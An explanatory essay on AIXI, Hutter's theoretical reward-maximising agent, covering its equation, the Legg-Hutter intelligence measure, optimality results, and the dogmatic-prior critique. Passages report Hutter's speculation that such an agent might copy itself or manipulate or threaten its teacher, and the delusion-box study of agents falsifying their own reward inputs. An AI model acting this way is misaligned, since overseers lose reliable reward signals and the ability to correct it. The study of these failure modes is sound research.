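# AIXI as a model of real intelligence, and the reward signal its environment computes

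## What AIXI is and how its environment produces the reward

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that begins with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them from experience, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, which concerns how to predict any sequence that a computer program could generate, with decision theory, which concerns how to act once the probabilities are known. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could finish the calculation that defines it. Researchers still use it as a model of what intelligence would be if computing power were unlimited, and some draw conclusions from it about real machines, animals, or people. In AIXI's definition, the reward comes to the agent from outside, and how far one can trust such conclusions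 depends a good deal on this feature.

### The loop between agent and environment

The model divides time into cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. The environment is whatever receives the actions and produces the percepts. The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far, and an agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action given the history.

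Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg illustrate the loop with a coin game in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Before two tossed coins settle, the player guesses how many will land heads. The guess (0, 1 or 2) is the action. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is 1 dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are badly biased, a player who keeps track of past tosses will notice and switch to another guess. Rewards can also be much rarer. A chess-playing agent might receive 0 at every move until the game ends.

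Legg and Hutter argue that an agent can show intelligence only when it has something to achieve, so it must be given a goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. One could explain the goal in words, but that presupposes language, and explanation works poorly even with dogs. So they add a reward channel, which signals only how good the agent's current situation is. In a narrow sense, every agent in this framework has the same fixed goal, to get as much reward as possible, but in a broad sense the goal can be anything, since nothing restricts what causes the reward. They compare this to animal training, in which the dog always wants treats and the trainer decides which trick earns one.

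### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it needs a set of hypotheses about its environment, a starting probability for each, and a rule for revising those probabilities as it receives percepts.

The rule is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability (its prior) by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) gives the example of a coin that is either fair, double-headed or double-tailed, with each possibility starting at 1/3. Four tosses give four heads. The double-headed hypothesis gave this probability 1, the fair one 1/16, and the double-tailed one 0. After rescaling, the probabilities are 16/17 for the double-headed coin, 1/17 for the fair coin and 0 for the double-tailed coin. The chance of a fifth head, averaged over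 the two remaining hypotheses according to their probabilities, is 33/34.

Infinitely many hypotheses cannot all start with the same probability, because equal shares of 1 would each be zero. Solomonoff instead gave simpler hypotheses higher starting probabilities, and measured a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the computer program that expresses it. For example, most people expect the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 to continue with 9, on the hypothesis that these are the odd numbers. A longer formula also yields 1, 3, 5, 7 but then gives 33. Both rules fit the data, yet nearly everyone finds the shorter one more believable. This preference for simpler explanations is called Occam's razor, and program length gives a way to express it in numbers.

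The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program whatever. An ordinary computer would be equivalent to one if it had endless memory and never broke down, as Legg remarks. Now imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of 3 bits comes up with probability 1/8, and one of 5 bits with probability 1/32; every extra bit halves the chance. Solomonoff took the prior probability that a sequence begins with a string x to be the probability that a program written in this way prints a sequence beginning with x:

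$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the universal machine, p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and the star means that any output may follow x. A program that prints 1s forever takes one short line of code. A program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long, by Legg's estimate, so its output has a far smaller prior probability. The length of the shortest program for something is its Kolmogorov complexity, written K. Giving each hypothesis the weight 2^(−K) produces another version of the prior, which agrees with the first up to a constant factor. Both are called the universal prior. The choice of universal machine changes these shortest lengths by only a bounded number of bits, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed extra program.

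Solomonoff's predictor takes no actions, and its guesses don't affect what comes next. Hutter extended it by letting the programs read actions as well as print percepts, and by adding a rule for choosing the actions.

### The equation

Suppose AIXI has been through k − 1 cycles and will live for m cycles in all. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the action it takes in cycle k in a single line, which in slightly shortened notation reads:

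$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a is an action, e is a percept (an observation o followed by a reward r), q is a program, and the subscript 1:m means "from cycle 1 to cycle m". The formula is easiest to read from the right-hand end outwards.

The last sum runs over every program q that would print exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. Each such program contributes its weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(q). The first k − 1 actions and percepts have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that would have printed something else at a past cycle. This is Bayes' rule in its simplest form, since a deterministic program gives the actual history a probability of either 1 or 0, and the evidence therefore either leaves the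 program's weight unchanged or removes it. The sum is the combined weight of the programs that fit the past and would produce this particular future. Dividing by the total weight of all programs that fit the past would turn these weights into probabilities, but that divisor is the same for every action, so leaving it out does not affect the choice. Random environments need no separate treatment, since a random environment amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones.

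The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future, from cycle k to the end of the agent's life. The whole sum matters because, in a chess game where the only reward is for winning, an agent that considered only the next reward would have nothing to guide its opening moves. Hutter (2003) observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that such an agent would play very badly.

To the left of the bracket, sums and maxima alternate. For each possible action in cycle m, the last sum averages over the percepts the environment might return, and the maximum then selects the best action. The same two operations repeat for cycle m − 1 and so on back to the present cycle, where "arg max" returns the action itself instead of its value. The order matters because AIXI will see the percept of cycle k before it chooses the action of cycle k + 1, so its plan can depend on that percept. Computer scientists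 call this procedure expectimax. It resembles a chess program's search through moves and replies, except that it averages over possible percepts instead of assuming the opponent's best reply.

Given a universal machine, a lifetime m, and lists of possible actions and percepts, AIXI's defining equation determines every action it takes.

### Where the reward is computed

Each program q in the equation prints o₁r₁, o₂r₂ and so on, so the rewards are part of its output. Nothing else in the equation computes a reward; the square bracket only adds up numbers that q has already printed. A hypothesis about the environment is therefore also a hypothesis about what is rewarded. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), explicitly defines an environment as the combination of its dynamics (how the world changes and what the agent sees of it) and a reward function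 that assigns a number to each change and action. Two programs could print the same observations forever and still be different environments because they reward different things. AIXI could tell which one it was in only from the rewards.

AIXI has to learn what is rewarded in the same way it learns everything else. Suppose it has won a hundred games of chess and received a reward of 1 for each. The program "reward a win" fits this history, and so does "reward a win in the first hundred games, and a loss after that". The second program is longer and starts with a lower weight, so AIXI keeps trying to win. If the rewards did reverse, the first program would no longer fit, and AIXI would start losing on purpose, because its only goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards.

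In Hutter's 2003 exposition, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines joined by a pair of tapes. Each writes on the tape that the other reads, and each has a private work tape. Without the reward, the two machines would be symmetrical, and either could be called the agent. Hutter deliberately makes the environment provide the reward. He reasons that humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and that they will want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong, not the reverse. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) assumes rewards between 0 and 1 for convenience, since multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best policy the same, at least where the environment is a proper probability distribution.

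"Outside the agent" has a formal sense here, and it is not the same as outside the body. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward combines signals from human teachers with a measure of its own condition, such as the charge in its battery. The battery sits inside the robot. In the equation it nevertheless belongs to q, together with the teachers and the rest of the world, because the agent proper is only the part that turns histories into actions. (An agent modelled in this way, touching the world only through inputs and outputs, is called dualistic or Cartesian.)

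### An example with two environments

A toy case shows how the parts of the equation work together. Suppose only two programs are possible and the observations are always blank, so the agent can learn only from the rewards. It can go Left or Right.

| Environment | Length | Weight | Share of total | Reward for Left | Reward for Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
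| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first cycle, Left is worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48, and Right is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60. AIXI chooses Right, although it assigns a probability of 0.8 to A, where Left is better. The 0.2 chance of gaining 1 in B by going Right outweighs the 0.8 chance of losing 0.1 in A.

Suppose the reward is 0.5. Environment B would have given a reward of 1, so B drops out of the sum and A now has all the weight. Left is worth 0.6 and Right 0.5, so AIXI goes Left from then on. Its estimate of the world and its behaviour have changed, but it still maximises the same thing. The 0.5 was both part of the reward AIXI seeks and the evidence that settled which environment it was in.

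A lifetime of two cycles also shows why the maxima and sums have to alternate. If the agent had to choose both moves in advance, its best plan would be Right twice, worth 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.20 on average. AIXI goes Right and chooses its second move after seeing the first reward. It collects 0.5 + 0.6 in A and 1 + 1 in B, for an average of 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.28. The extra 0.08 comes from being able to react to the first reward.

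### Legg-Hutter intelligence

The same ingredients give a way to score any agent, and not just to define one. After collecting some seventy informal definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter condensed them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version in *Universal Intelligence* is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

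where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. In words, an agent's Legg-Hutter intelligence is its expected reward added up over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The goal needs no symbol of its own, because each environment brings its goal along in the rewards it pays.

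AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, since it maximises expected reward under the same weighting that the measure uses. In a simplified version of the toy case, A and B are the only environments, the agent lives for two cycles, and all rewards are halved so that no total exceeds 1. An agent that always goes Left scores 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.075. One that always goes Right scores 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/32 × 1, or about 0.094. AIXI scores 1/8 × 0.55 + 1/32 × 1 = 0.100. An agent scores well on the measure by doing well across environments, so the top scorer need not be the best in each one. In environment A alone, the agent that always goes Left gets 0.6 and AIXI gets 0.55.

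Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, gets a very low score under Legg and Hutter's measure because chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing anywhere else. They accept this result and rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations. That ranking is debatable, but it follows from measuring performance across "a wide range" of environments. Nobody can compute a real agent's exact score because K is not computable, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the formula as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

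### Three ways to use AIXI as a model

People who call AIXI a model of intelligence may mean that it is a standard for judging agents, a prediction of how agents behave, or an ideal to approximate. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others. Perfect play in chess, which one could in principle find by searching the game to its end, can serve all three purposes. It is a standard for judging any player. It predicts the moves of grandmasters quite well in simple endgames, but predicts those of beginners poorly. Chess programs approximate it by searching as deep as time allows and estimating the rest.

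AIXI can be treated as an ideal, an upper bound on what any general agent could achieve. Legg's thesis mainly treats it this way, presenting universal agents as an upper bound on the performance of general-purpose computable agents. It says the theory had mainly been used until then to study machine superintelligence mathematically. Genewein and colleagues likewise place AIXI at the far end of a scale of intelligence, which real systems can approach only from below. The upper bound can be useful even if no real agent works like AIXI internally, but only if expected reward over all computable environments is the right thing to measure.

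AIXI can be read as a prediction of how capable agents will behave. Hutter uses it this way when he asks what his humanoid robot would do if released into society. He expects it to improve itself, since that helps to increase reward, and to make copies of itself if it believes they would serve its goals. He lists manipulating or threatening its teacher among the ways it might get more reward. He thinks it would probably not "take drugs" (hack its own reward system), because an early death would reduce its total long-term reward. These are informal guesses about AIXI itself, and Hutter calls many of the questions essentially unexplored. Applying them to another agent requires assuming that it also picks its actions for the reward it expects them to bring, which does not follow from AIXI's equation. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared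 with a network architecture together with its training procedure. A finished language model should be compared with an AIXI that has already taken in the same training data.

As a design, AIXI is something for engineers to approximate. Hutter had high hopes of this in 2012, when a scaled-down version had learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being told the rules. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, are less enthusiastic. They regard it as a formal model of what AI should be constructing, and "far from being a blueprint" for constructing it. An engineer who dislikes the external reward can keep the sum over programs and put some other quantity in the square bracket, but someone using AIXI to predict the behaviour of real agents can't, because whether those agents pursue their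 reward is a question of fact.

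## The case for AIXI as the ideal of intelligence

Legg and Hutter claim that AIXI is the ideal of intelligence, not only a useful model. If their measure captures what intelligence is, the agent with the highest possible score is the ideal, and real agents differ from it only in how far they fall short. The claim therefore depends first on an argument about what "intelligence" means, and only then on any theorem.

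### One definition from seventy

Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, several of which mention goals and environments. The computer scientist David Fogel, for instance, calls a system intelligent if it "generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments". Other definitions list abilities. One, from a statement signed by 52 experts, includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and learning from experience. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter treat such abilities as means to achieving goals. Someone who lacked one of them would do worse in some environments, so a definition based on success covers them all. It also allows for abilities that no human has.

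They then check whether the formal measure ranks simple agents as expected. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. The table-keeping learner that they rank above Deep Blue scores higher, but it misses the pattern in a game that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one. A learner with a longer memory finds that pattern and still handles everything the table-keeping learner could. On a playground slide, resting brings a small reward and climbing brings none until the ride down. A learner that considers only the next reward mostly stays at the bottom, while one that looks two rewards ahead climbs. Each improvement raises the score, and removing every limit on memory, foresight and the range of hypotheses gives AIXI.

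Some rival definitions add a condition about resources. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as a capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses alongside Legg and Hutter's. Legg and Hutter consider the condition either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if limited resources are a fact of life, no definition needs to mention them, and that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter would call such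 a table intelligent if it did well across a wide range of environments, regardless of how it worked.

The case is consistent, but it depends on judging intelligence by results. AIXI succeeds by considering every program and every future, which no real agent can do. Anyone who thinks intelligence consists in doing well without such a search, by knowing what to ignore, will see AIXI as a standard for results but not as the ideal of intelligence.

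### What the external reward is for

Each environment comes with its own goal, so the same agent can take on chess, sequence prediction or driving without being changed. Genewein and colleagues point out that the possible tasks include cooperative ones and worlds whose rules keep changing, both of which many standard machine learning frameworks exclude.

Legg and Hutter do not think that rewards for particular agents literally exist in the world. Strictly speaking, they write, "reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment". Humans make this interpretation internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. Legg and Hutter therefore consider making the reward part of the agent, but object that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless. They suggest that the human equivalent might be taking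 drugs. A more accurate model, they say, would add a third component, a goal system that reads the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They include this system in the environment because that is sufficient for their purposes.

By their own account, the external reward is a simplification, but it lets a single proof cover every computable task.

### The top of the scale

*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter wrote with Genewein and eleven others, uses AIXI to reason about machines far more capable than people. Because forecasts that extrapolate from present systems may fail if later systems work differently, Genewein and colleagues propose also reasoning from the theoretical limit. They call human-level systems AGI and use ASI (artificial superintelligence) for systems that outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single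 problem. AIXI is more capable still. On their account, the Legg-Hutter measure runs continuously from the simplest agents to AIXI, with no point at the human level where progress would have to stop.

Proponents of AIXI claim only that it is optimal on average, under the universal prior. A specialised system such as a large neural network may well beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. As the tests become broader, AIXI must eventually outperform the specialised system, provided it has received the same training data. The theory also bounds how much any learner can learn from its data, because Solomonoff's predictor makes the fewest errors on average over all computable environments.

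All this assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the physical world. Legg and Hutter defend the assumption by arguing that no known law of physics violates it. Quantum computers, for example, can solve some problems faster than ordinary computers, but they cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer could not compute with enough time.

Genewein and colleagues concede that AIXI is incomputable and that turning the theory into practical algorithms has proved difficult. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a modern combustion engine. They also grant that AIXI theory has not been the main force behind modern AI, that AIXI's hypotheses exclude any world containing AIXI itself, and that one may question whether an average over all computable worlds is the relevant measure for ours.

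### The claim that real learners converge on AIXI

An upper bound can be correct without being very informative about the agents below it. AIXI would be more informative if capable agents came to resemble it, and AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit announced in July 2026, is based on the belief that they will. Its core team is Cole Wyeth, the founder; Hutter, the research director; and Aram Ebtekar, a research scientist. Wyeth and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, so the paper and the lab's announcement are not independent endorsements. The lab wants to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence threatens humanity's survival, and to develop safeguards by studying variants of AIXI and adapting the best ones to systems built on language models.

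Its founders write that they believe long-horizon continual reinforcement learners "converge towards some version of AIXI as they become increasingly powerful". Such agents learn from reward over one unbroken life, not in separate episodes, and take distant rewards into account. In the announcement, they say that the claim needs more rigour and that they are unsure how closely such agents would come to match AIXI, or by what path. They also do not know how best to model agents that are part of their world and reason about themselves as they improve, how limits on computation interact with the preference for simple hypotheses, or whether some other predictor might be better than Solomonoff's. One reader replied that a theorist could plausibly define a sequence of agents that converges on AIXI, but that he saw little reason to expect the same of systems trained by today's popular methods.

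Wyeth provisionally takes a position he calls the "modest stance". On this view, AIXI exhibits the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence, and any simpler model would leave some of them out. According to the announcement, the central problem is how to teach an agent to act competently on people's behalf without the agent corrupting the teaching during the process. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. That assumption rules out traps, so it removes the hard part of the problem, which is how to generalise safely around traps one has never fallen into. AIXI's environments include traps of every computable kind. AIXI Labs would rather study efficient algorithms for such environments, but nobody has provably correct ones.

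The modest stance is much easier to defend than the convergence claim, because it requires only that AIXI be general enough to state the problem. But it gives no reason to expect any particular machine to behave like AIXI.

### What the theorems establish

The claim that AIXI is optimal is based mainly on three results. One is that AIXI has the maximal Legg-Hutter score, which follows directly from its definition.

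AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If such a policy existed, its weighted average across environments would be higher than AIXI's, because every environment has a positive weight. But AIXI has the highest possible average.

Solomonoff's predictor makes a limited number of wrong guesses on any sequence of bits that a deterministic program could print. However long the sequence runs, the total is at most a fixed multiple of its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. AIXI has a version of this guarantee. As it acts, its estimate of the reward that its own policy will bring converges to the true value. The guarantee does not cover actions that it never takes.

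The theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance applies to classes of environments in which a single policy eventually becomes optimal in every environment in the class. The class of all computable environments is not one of these, as Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), correcting Legg and Hutter's 2007 claim that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent could. Without further assumptions about the universal machine, Leike and Hutter cannot even show that AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown payouts.

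### When AIXI stops exploring

An agent that doesn't know its environment must sometimes try actions that look inferior, in case they turn out better. Genewein and colleagues describe how AIXI does this without a special rule, exploring when the information is likely to increase its later reward and stopping once it is sufficiently certain. Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote that report, had shown years earlier that AIXI can stop exploring too soon.

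In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) distinguish two standards of optimality for a learning agent. A strongly optimal agent eventually acts as well as possible in every environment of a given class. A weakly optimal agent does so on average over time, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become increasingly rare. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard, but in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets it.

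A simplified version of an example from Lattimore and Hutter shows how the failure arises. In environment A, going Up always gives a reward of 1/2 and going Down gives nothing. Environment B is the same, except that after a long unbroken run of Down, each further Down gives 1. Suppose the run takes up a quarter of the total weight the agent places on future rewards. Going Up forever is worth 1/2 in both environments. Making the run is worth 3/4 in B, where the agent keeps going Down afterwards, but only 3/8 in A, where it gets nothing during the run and 1/2 after switching to Up.

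Suppose these are the only two hypotheses, with a 3-bit program for A and a 5-bit program for B. The agent then gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. The experiment is worth 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.45, which is less than 0.5, so the agent goes Up. It receives 1/2, as both hypotheses predicted. Its probabilities therefore stay the same, so it goes Up in every later cycle and never finds out if it is in B.

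Lattimore and Hutter use such a pair to show that no agent can meet the strong standard, at least when it discounts future rewards in a way that a computer could calculate. An agent that becomes optimal in A must at some point permanently stop choosing Down many times in a row. One can then write a version of B in which the prize only becomes available after that point. They also show that no computable agent can meet even the weak standard. Given any program for choosing actions, one can write an environment that runs the same program, gives a reward of 0 for the action it selects, and gives the maximum reward of 1 for any other action, so the agent always gets 0.

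These results help AIXI's defenders somewhat, since every computer program fails this test. The agent in the example is also making the right bet given its probabilities, and calling that a failure means judging it by knowledge it lacked. Legg and Hutter made a similar point in 2007 with a game in which a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes has won the note every time so far, but unknown to the player, a yes in the thirteenth round will get him shot. The intelligent answer in that round is still yes, and a less intelligent player who survives by saying no is just lucky.

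### A universal prior that forbids exploration

This defence is only as good as the prior the bet depends on. Leike and Hutter show that even very strange priors can meet the requirements for a universal prior. Their "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow almost any policy one chooses.

1. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always go Left", and a small number ε, say 0.01. Scale rewards so that the value of any future lies between 0 and 1.
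2. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, that is, the average of all the environments' predictions under a universal prior.
3. Define a new environment ν. While the agent does what π would do, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. As soon as the agent does anything else, ν pays 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
4. Form a new mixture by giving ν a large weight and ξ a small one:

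$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Because π is computable, ν is a legitimate hypothesis. The new mixture still gives every environment positive weight, so it is a universal mixture, and some universal machine produces it.

An AIXI that uses ξ′ and has followed π so far has no evidence favouring either component, because both assign the same probability to everything it has seen. With ε at 0.01, ν keeps a probability of 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and ξ keeps the remaining 0.0099. If the agent departs from π, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it can expect at most 0.0099. If it continues with π, it can expect whatever π would earn under ξ, so continuing is strictly better whenever that is more than 0.01.

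AIXI will therefore keep following π as long as it expects π to earn more than a hundredth of the maximum reward. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets one bit in three right earns an average of 1/3, so a dogmatic AIXI can stick to it and do worse than someone guessing by coin toss. In a bandit problem, it can stay forever with any slot machine that pays something.

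An AIXI with a strange prior gets the maximum score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure if the measure uses that same prior. Under an ordinary prior, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores almost as high as AIXI under some universal prior. In 2007 Legg and Hutter wrote that their measure depends on no subjective criteria, though they acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change how some agents rank. In 2015 Hutter and Leike called the measure "entirely subjective".

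Pareto optimality fails in a different way. Every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from even a foolish policy. If a challenger supposedly dominates some policy, the two must choose different actions after some shared history. For every such case, the class contains what Leike and Hutter call a "buddy environment", which replays that history and then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that makes the original policy's choice and 0 forever to any other. The challenger does worse there, so it does not dominate the original policy.

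The result about prediction still holds, because changing the universal machine changes the number of errors Solomonoff's predictor makes by at most a constant. The predictor receives the next bit whatever it guessed, so the data eventually correct a bad prior. But AIXI's actions determine which data it gets, so a prior that makes experiments look too dangerous to try also prevents it from collecting the evidence that would correct that prior.

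### Three replies

Defenders can accept all this and reply that AIXI was only ever optimal relative to a prior, which is how Genewein and colleagues state the guarantee. Every learner has to start from some assumptions, and the dogmatic AIXI reasons correctly from absurd ones. Leike and Hutter themselves say that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but as a "relative theory" that depends on the universal machine. This reply means that there is no longer a single upper bound on intelligence. It also weakens the comparison with thermodynamics. The maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends on two temperatures that anyone can measure, whereas a different agent reaches the maximum of the Legg-Hutter scale for each choice of universal machine.

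Another reply is that some machines are natural and the dogmatic ones are not. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who tried in 2010 to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that the ranking he was looking for does not exist. One could instead require that a machine and some standard machine simulate each other with short programs, but then one would have to justify the choice of standard. The requirement may also exclude few machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine with ε at 0.01 needs no more than 7 extra bits to simulate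 the ordinary one. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the complexity of the ordinary machine and the chosen policy, and "always go Left" is a very simple policy.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may be a problem in practice as well as in theory. They suggest that the remedy may be to train a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which would let the world shape the prior before the agent acts. More data would not help an agent that is already dogmatic, because the environment ν is consistent with any data as long as the agent obeys.

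One can also change the agent. Lattimore and Hutter construct a variant of AIXI that explores often enough to meet the weak standard, provided that it discounts the future geometrically, by a fixed percentage per step. For some other ways of discounting, no agent can meet it. Lattimore later defined BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration, which meets the weak standard whichever universal machine is used. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right goal. BayesExp must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Also, an agent that falls into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, because no action would do better. An AIXI with a sensible prior would avoid a cliff that BayesExp would eventually test, and most people would consider AIXI the more intelligent of the two.

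### Whether every computable world should count

An average over all computable worlds may seem a poor standard for agents that live in only one. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) contrasts it with AI researcher Ben Goertzel's definition of intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and finds that this practical emphasis is somewhat lost in AIXI's all-encompassing design. The weighting sharpens the contrast, because an environment that takes 100 more bits to describe counts for about 10³⁰ times less. Tiny artificial games therefore dominate the score, and anything as complex as a city hardly affects it. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses. A critic could reasonably take this as evidence against the measure.

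Part of the objection has good answers. An agent does not know in advance which world it is in, and assessing it in only one world would reward luck, as in the game with the banknotes. Some weighting is also unavoidable. If every possible problem had equal weight, then according to the "No Free Lunch" theorems no method would do better on average than any other. Legg and Hutter correctly reply to critics who cite these theorems that their own average is not uniform, but their reply also shows how much depends on the weights.

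The objection is also weaker against AIXI than against the score, because the average describes where AIXI starts. AIXI discards the programs that do not fit each new percept, so after a long life in a city the simple games have dropped out of its calculations. By then the prior affects only what AIXI expects from things it has not tried.

The measure is harder to defend as a way of ranking real agents. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting it to tasks of present or future human interest. A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees and introduce strong assumptions. A soft, probabilistic restriction, their other option, would give more weight to tasks that matter to people without excluding the rest. Because a task here includes its reward function, whoever sets these weights has to decide which rewards are worth pursuing as well as which worlds are likely.

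## The case for keeping the ideal but replacing the reward signal

Some researchers accept almost everything in AIXI's equation, agreeing that a capable agent should weigh hypotheses by simplicity, revise them by Bayes' rule and choose the plan with the best expected outcome. They object only to the square bracket, which adds up rewards from the environment. If a reward signal is meant to stand for a finished job, an agent that maximises the signal has a reason to secure it without finishing the job. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside reinforcement learning agents for this reason and assumes that an advanced AI would instead have a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs".

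### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modeled this worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They split AIXI's environment into an inner environment, where the agent's actual tasks are, and a device they call a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box first. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program that the box runs on whatever passes through it. At the start the box changes nothing, but the agent can program it to show anything. The box stands for any means by which an agent could alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

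Suppose a warehouse robot has ten steps left. Honest packing earns it 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. Programming the box that reports its reward takes one step, which earns nothing, but the box then reports a reward of 1 at each of the other nine steps, for a total of 9. A robot that maximises reward will therefore program the box. With only two steps left it would keep packing, since that earns 1.2 and programming the box earns 1, but with three steps left programming the box earns 2 and packing only 1.8. The robot doesn't need to be sure that programming the box will work. If it fails with ten steps left, the robot has lost one step and packs for the other nine, earning 5.4, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in six.

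Ring and Orseau derive a more cautious threshold because they allow that honest behaviour might earn the full reward if there is no box. Their agent starts using the box once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing, if not sooner, where r is the average reward for honest behaviour. For r = 0.6, this threshold is about 0.71.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares four agents that learn and plan in the same way but maximise different things. Each agent can program a "delusion box" that alters the inputs it receives from the environment. The reward-maximising agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 forever.

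The goal-seeking agent applies a built-in test to its observations instead of receiving a reward. The value of passing the test halves with each step of delay. The agent uses the box because faking success can be quicker than succeeding. If three observations are enough to pass the test, but the agent needs ten actions to pass it without the box, it will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1 in 128 to the box existing.

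The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it uses the box to make its observations perfectly predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, so it values surprising observations. The box can only show this agent the output of a program the agent wrote, which teaches it nothing, so the agent mostly leaves the box alone.

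Ring and Orseau offer these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Such an agent is a poor fit for anyone who wants parcels packed, because parcels matter to its objective only as something to learn from. The comparison is more useful for diagnosing why agents use the box. All four agents have the same universal prior and planning procedure, so three of them must use the box because of what they maximise.

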